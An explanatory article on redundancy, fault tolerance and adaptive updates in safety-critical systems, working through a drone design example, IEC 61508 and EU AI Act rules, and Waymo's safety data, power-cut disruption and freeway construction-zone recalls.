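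### Breaking the drone on purpose

It would take about three million crash-free flights to show directly that the drone crashes less than once in a million flights. Testing the parts is much faster. It takes about 300 successful releases to check the parachute's failure rate, 300 correctly handled controller faults to check the switch, and 30,000 flights without a failure to check a single controller.

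These tests provide little information about the beta factor. Even three controller failures in 30,000 flights would be far too few to show whether 5% or 20% of failures are shared. But the design doesn't depend much on this number. If 20% of failures were shared, controller failures would cause about 0.2 crashes per million flights, still well within the limit. Even if all of them were shared, the result would be the same as for one controller and a parachute.

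The design depends much more on the assumption that the parachute and the controller fail for unrelated reasons. A failing controller might leave the drone tumbling, which could tangle the parachute's lines in the rotors. If this happened in one in six controller failures, it would use up the entire budget. Engineers therefore have to test the parachute on drones that are tumbling, flying low or without main power, as well as on one that is hovering steadily.

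Tests should also combine faults with difficult conditions, for example by cutting off GPS in a strong wind when the battery is nearly at its limit. It is sensible to start in simulation, which is cheap and can't damage the drone. Tests on a real drone over empty ground can then show where the simulation was wrong.

### What standards and laws require

IEC 61508 is an international standard for safety systems that use electronics, and many industries base their own standards on it. It ranks safety functions in four levels, with level 4 the most demanding. Level 2 requires fewer than one failure in 100 uses, so a parachute that fails once in 100 uses would just miss it.

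The standard defines hardware fault tolerance as the number of hardware faults a system can survive without losing its safety function. Under one of its two methods, the level a designer can claim depends on this number and on the share of failures that are safe or detected, so good fault detection can replace some redundancy. If that share is between 90% and 99% for a complex part such as a microprocessor, the designer can claim up to level 2 without redundancy, or level 3 if the system tolerates one fault.

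Designers must also account for failures with a common cause. The IEC's draft of Part 6 (2025) includes ways to estimate shared hardware failures with the beta factor. These methods don't cover a software mistake that two identical controllers share. The IEC's draft of Part 2 (2025) gives measures to avoid and control design mistakes during specification, development and integration.

The IEC (2010) published the current edition of IEC 61508, and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the next one. According to the IEC, the changes to Part 2 include new requirements for common-cause failures and for the functions that detect faults.

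In the European Union, Article 15 of the AI Act covers both redundancy and continued learning. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) points out that the article applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires these systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. The article permits designers to achieve this through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, but does not require redundancy or set a failure rate.

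The article is stricter about systems that keep learning after release. Their developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs. An inspection drone could have this problem if it missed a certain kind of rust, recorded the bridge as sound, and later trained on its own records.

These rules do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by use, such as those for biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products.

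Even then, Article 15 will not bind the drone's maker directly, because drones come under EU aviation law. The European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules on AI safety components. Machinery such as warehouse robots also has its own law, and the Commission must add matching requirements to it that apply by 2 August 2028.

The AI Act has a separate provision for changes that a maker plans in advance. A system that keeps learning can make these changes without a new assessment if the maker described them at the first one. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices under a 2022 law. A maker can submit a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. The FDA's guidance of December 2024 recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, explain how the maker will develop and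 test them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application.

This is a practical way to limit adaptation, though it works less well for changes nobody can describe in advance. A similar plan for the drone might let the company retrain its rust detector every month if each version passes a fixed set of tests, but not change the parachute rule.

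### When to leave parts out

Extra weight is a serious problem for a drone. With the same rotors, the power needed to hover rises roughly with the weight to the power of 1.5, so a drone that is 10% heavier needs about 15% more power, and a one-hour flight shrinks to about 52 minutes. The company needs about 15% more flights to do the same work. Each extra flight adds a take-off and landing, when the drone is too low for its parachute.

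Spares also need maintenance, because a part that nobody uses can fail without anyone noticing. Suppose the parachute has a 0.1% chance each week of becoming unusable, perhaps through damp. If technicians inspect it every 20 weeks, it will be unusable about 1% of the time, which doubles its original failure rate. With yearly inspections, the figure is about 2.6%. Technicians can also create shared failures, for example by loading the same wrong settings into both controllers.

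The second controller is worth this trouble because, with the parachute fitted, it reduces crashes from 1.0 to 0.06 per million flights. The switch and other added equipment would cancel that benefit only if they brought the drone down about 94 times per million flights, nearly as often as a single controller fails.

The parachute is harder to justify if the controllers are much more reliable. If it opens by mistake 20 times in a million flights, that is acceptable when it also prevents six crashes. But if the two controllers failed together only once in ten million flights, and other hazards were equally rare, the drone would meet its limit without a parachute. Removing it would save weight and avoid the 20 needless descents.

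The company might also avoid some hazards by changing the job. A drone on a cable can draw power from the ground and cannot fly away, so it can use a smaller battery and simpler navigation. It can't inspect a long bridge in one flight, and the cable may snag, but for a single factory roof it could be cheaper and more reliable.

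## What does the record of driverless cars show?

Companies already run thousands of driverless cars that rely on backup parts, fallbacks and frequent software changes. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has published the most data. On city streets, its cars have had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. But they blocked junctions during a power cut in December 2025, and in November 2026 California barred them from its freeways because they kept driving into construction zones. Nobody has reported that broken hardware caused either problem.

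### What the cars carry in duplicate

Waymo's safety reports describe backups for the systems a car needs in order to stop safely.

| Function | Backup | What happens after a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | A second computer that runs all the time | It brings the car to a safe stop |
| Braking | A complete second braking system | Either system can stop the car |
| Steering | Two motors with separate controllers and power supplies | Either motor can steer |
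| Power | Separate sources for the critical driving systems | The critical systems keep running |
| Sensing | Several kinds of sensor with overlapping views, and a separate collision-avoidance system | The separate system slows or stops the car if the main one misses an object |

The brakes and steering each have two systems in parallel, either of which can do the job. The second computer only has to stop the car, not finish the trip. An ordinary car needs less duplication because its driver can still steer and brake if the power assistance fails.

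Waymo's fifth-generation cars have 29 cameras, six radars and five lidars, which measure distance by timing reflected laser pulses. The sixth generation has 13 cameras, six radars and four lidars. Waymo says the smaller set still gives overlapping views all around the car, so the number of sensors in a car is a poor measure of its redundancy.

### Why stopping is not always safe

After a serious fault, a driverless car should reach what SAE International, an engineering society, calls a minimal risk condition. This is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Some risk may remain, because even the safest available place to stop may be dangerous.

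Suppose a driverless car stops in a freeway lane in fog, and the driver behind is travelling at 65 miles per hour and can see 80 metres ahead. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and firm braking of 7 metres per second squared, that driver needs about 104 metres to stop and would hit the stationary car at about 41 miles per hour. The driverless car would be safer on the shoulder, but it needs working steering, sensors and computing to get there. It therefore has to keep operating after a fault (fail-operational) until it can stop in a safe place (fail-safe).

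Pulling over can also be the wrong choice. In October 2023 another driver's car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, which was owned by General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the crash for Cruise, found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, for which pulling over would have been a suitable response.

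### Cameras alone or a mix of sensors

Waymo and most other driverless-car companies combine cameras with radar and lidar. Tesla began dropping radar from its new cars in 2021 and relies on cameras.

There are reasonable arguments for Tesla's choice. People drive mainly by sight, and roads, signs and signals are designed to be seen. Cameras are cheap, so Tesla can put them on every car it sells and collect video from millions of drivers. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, also argues that extra sensors can make a car less safe, because its software has to choose between them when their readings conflict.

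The argument for combining sensors is that they have different weaknesses. Cameras work poorly in glare and darkness, while lidar supplies its own light and measures distance directly. Radar works through fog and measures how fast an object is approaching. In October 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance software after four crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian. Human drivers were supposed to be supervising those cars, so the crashes do not directly test driverless cars, but they are the kind that critics of a camera-only design would expect.

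Musk's point about disagreement reflects a real trade-off. Suppose a camera system and a lidar system each miss one obstacle in 1,000, independently, and each raises a false alarm once in 1,000 miles. A car that brakes when either system detects something misses one obstacle in a million, but brakes for nothing about twice as often as a car with one system. A car that brakes only when both agree has few false alarms but misses about two obstacles in 1,000. Engineers can do better than either rule by giving each sensor more weight in the conditions that suit it, so disagreement alone is a weak reason to remove a sensor.

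No published comparison settles the dispute, because Tesla and Waymo also differ in their maps, software, operating areas and use of remote staff. After the San Francisco power cut, Musk wrote that Tesla's robotaxis had been "unaffected", according to City AM's *Waymo’s Black Mirror moment raises questions for London launch*. But Tesla's cars in the city had people in the driver's seat at the time, which probably mattered more than their use of cameras.

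### Do two sensing channels multiply reliability?

Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driving systems, develops one sensing channel that uses only cameras and another that uses only radar and lidar. Each is supposed to detect everything the car needs to drive. Mobileye argues that because the channels are separate, their failure rates can be multiplied together, so it can test each one to a modest standard and still claim a very low failure rate for the pair.

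If each of two channels makes a dangerous mistake in one hour out of 10,000, and the mistakes are independent, both make one in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. If 1% of the mistakes have a shared cause, this happens about once in a million hours, or 100 times as often. The estimate that assumes independence is right within a factor of two only if no more than about one mistake in 10,000 has a shared cause.

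Some causes of failure affect only one channel. Low sun can blind a camera without affecting lidar, and a metal sign can interfere with radar without affecting a camera. Heavy rain, snow and fog degrade both cameras and lidar, but not always in the same way. A camera may miss an object while a lidar detects one that isn't there. Both channels may also misinterpret a difficult scene, such as a person carrying a large sheet of plywood. Similarly hard inputs caused many of the shared failures in programs written by separate teams. A mistake in the instructions for labelling the training data may also lead both channels to make the same error.

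Mobileye's argument also covers only what the car detects. If both channels correctly report a row of cones, the car still has to decide what the cones mean and where to drive. Separate sensing channels cannot correct a mistake in that decision.

Separate channels are still likely to reduce missed obstacles considerably. But, as with redundant software, testing each channel separately cannot justify a reliability figure obtained by multiplying the results.

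### Waymo's record to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. On its safety data page, Waymo compares their crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
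| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Any airbag deployed | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The Waymo figures come from crash reports that federal rules require, and they include crashes that were someone else's fault. The human figures come from police reports and estimates of miles driven. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because crash rates vary between neighbourhoods.

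Police never hear about many minor crashes, so Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported and raises the benchmark to account for them. Without that correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%. The airbag comparison uses no such correction and shows a reduction of 82%, so the finding that Waymo's cars crash less doesn't depend on the assumption.

The reduction in serious crashes is based on very few events. Waymo's cars had about three, compared with 58 expected from human drivers. Allowing only for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Waymo does not report deaths separately because its cars have not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison.

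Waymo's injury crash rate was 90% below the human benchmark in San Francisco but only 65% below it in Los Angeles. Its rates in the two cities were similar, at 0.67 and 0.86, while the human benchmarks were 6.71 and 2.49. Much of the gap between the two reductions therefore comes from the difference between the human benchmarks.

Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. The human benchmark leaves out freeways, and Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a separate comparison. The five cities also get little snow. The 82% figure applies to these conditions and doesn't measure how safe the cars are on freeways.

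Another objection is that the benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars, so a sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat. Waymo lacks the mileage data to compare its cars with sober drivers alone. But a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which Waymo cites, found that its cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than recent models with human drivers and 92% fewer than all cars with human drivers. The newness of Waymo's cars therefore explains little of the gap.

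The data also omit some of the harm a stationary car can do. Waymo counts a crash only if something touches its car, so the data include a crash in which another vehicle hits a stopped Waymo car, but not one in which two drivers swerve around it and hit each other. This rule matches how police records count vehicles, but it makes the data a poor measure of the harm caused by blocking roads.

Despite these limits, Waymo's cars have been much less likely than human-driven cars to be in a crash that injures someone, at least on the city streets where they operate.

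### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there. Traffic lights failed across the city. Fortune (2025) reported that some Waymo cars stopped at junctions with their hazard lights on, while others stopped in the middle, so drivers had to swerve round them.

Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car sometimes also sent a request to a remote worker to confirm that its choice was safe. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars waited for answers in streets that were already jammed. Waymo then suspended the service, directed the cars to pull over and brought them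 back to its depots in groups.

All the cars shared the same remote workers as a backup, and those workers' time ran short. A second computer or braking system could not have helped, since the first ones were working. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and says they had worked in smaller power cuts.

Such a backup can look more than adequate but fall far short when many cars need help at once. Suppose 1,000 cars each need help 1% of the time, independently. On average, ten need help at once, and 20 workers would be enough more than 99.8% of the time. If a power cut raises the share to 10%, about 100 cars need help at once and 80 of them have to wait. The company would need five times as many workers to cover a day that may come once in several years.

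Waiting was also a poor fallback in this case. A single car that stops and asks for help causes a small delay, but hundreds stopping at once can block the streets that ambulances and fire engines need.

California has since added a fallback. Under rules announced in April 2026, emergency officials can send a company an electronic request to make its cars leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. This should keep more cars from entering a blocked area, but a car already stuck in traffic or waiting for an answer may be unable to leave.

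### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving and then recalled the software on 3,871 cars.

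Waymo says in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), that the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The update improved recognition of construction zones, changed those priorities and made cars slow down when they detected a possible construction zone. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and made remote help more readily available. Every car capable of driverless operation had the new software by 29 June.

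The incidents resumed in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

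California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November. A DMV spokesperson quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working, despite the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem.

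Waymo said the closed-lane incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. It stopped freeway rides in its other cities too, then recalled 4,488 cars. On 30 November, Rivers reported that Waymo still had no fix beyond keeping the cars off freeways.

The June update did not solve the problem, and the published counts do not show whether it made incidents less frequent. Waymo's two filings describe 13 incidents in the 38 days to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days to 9 November. But these periods begin and end with incidents, the first filing mentions other events without describing them, and neither count comes with the number of freeway miles driven. If the cars drove five times as far on freeways in the autumn, the rate per mile would have fallen by more than 80%.

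At least 15 of the 24 incidents happened on three days. Cars with the same software that reach the same closure are likely to make the same mistake, so a fleet of thousands provides much less redundancy than its size suggests.

### How the organisation adapts

An individual Waymo car can slow down or choose another route, but much of the fleet's adaptation involves people. Remote workers help with situations the software finds difficult, and engineers change the software after something goes wrong.

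Remote assistance gives a car information from a person who can interpret an unusual scene, while the car keeps control of its own driving. It adds a kind of judgement very different from the software's, and Waymo says it is part of the reason the service could grow safely. But the car has to detect that it needs help, and a car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one may not request it. Remote assistance can also fail across a whole fleet if too many cars request help at once, if the mobile network goes down, or if workers follow the same mistaken instruction.

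Software updates let a company apply what it learns from one car to all the others. Waymo installed the June update across its fleet in about two weeks, far less time than a company would need to retrain thousands of human drivers. An update can spread a new mistake just as quickly. Installing it on part of the fleet first would limit the harm, but would leave the other cars with the old fault for longer.

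An update may also fail to fix the fault. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that NHTSA is examining whether that update failed, because most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix.

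Correcting one behaviour can disrupt another. After the power cut, Waymo gave its cars information about regional power failures so that they would cross junctions more decisively where the traffic lights were out. This should reduce the number of calls for help, but it also removes some of the human checks on the cars' decisions. Similarly, a car must give less priority to other hazards if it gives more to construction zones.

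When engineers lack a dependable fix, they can restrict the conditions in which a car drives. Waymo did this by withdrawing from freeways. After an empty car met a flooded road in April 2026, it also updated its maps and limited driving in bad weather. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, the software could detect water that might be too deep, slow down, and then drive in anyway. Such restrictions work without correcting the car's judgement, but they reduce the service passengers get. Trips without freeways take longer and can cost more (Walford, 2026, *No Mo’ Waymo on California Freeways CA DMV Bans Waymo Fwy Driving*).

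### Separating redundancy from adaptability

Most of Waymo's improvement over human drivers must come from better driving, such as paying constant attention and obeying speed limits, rather than from spare hardware. In an NHTSA survey of crashes from 2005 to 2007, vehicle part failure was the critical reason for only about 2%. Waymo's injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% below the human benchmark, while its rear-end injury crashes were only 48% below it.

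The spare hardware is still important. A car without a driver needs another way to stop if its main computer or brakes fail, and without one its crash rate might be much higher. Nobody outside Waymo can estimate how much higher, because the company's public data cover crashes and miles but not how often a backup took over or whether it worked.

The effect of adaptation is just as hard to isolate. Waymo combines results from many software versions because dividing them would leave too few crashes to compare. At 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, a version that drove 20 million miles would have about 13. That number would typically vary by three or four by chance, which is more than a 20% improvement would change it. A crash count also doesn't show whether a car adapted to a surprise or its ordinary rules already covered it.

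The failures are more informative because Waymo and its regulators have described their causes. They show that duplicated hardware did not protect the cars from a shortage of remote workers or a shared mistake about cones, and that the company could adapt quickly but incompletely. To measure the effect of redundancy or adaptation, researchers would need records of faults that the backups handled safely, and counts of the freeway miles the cars drove and the construction zones they encountered before and after each update.
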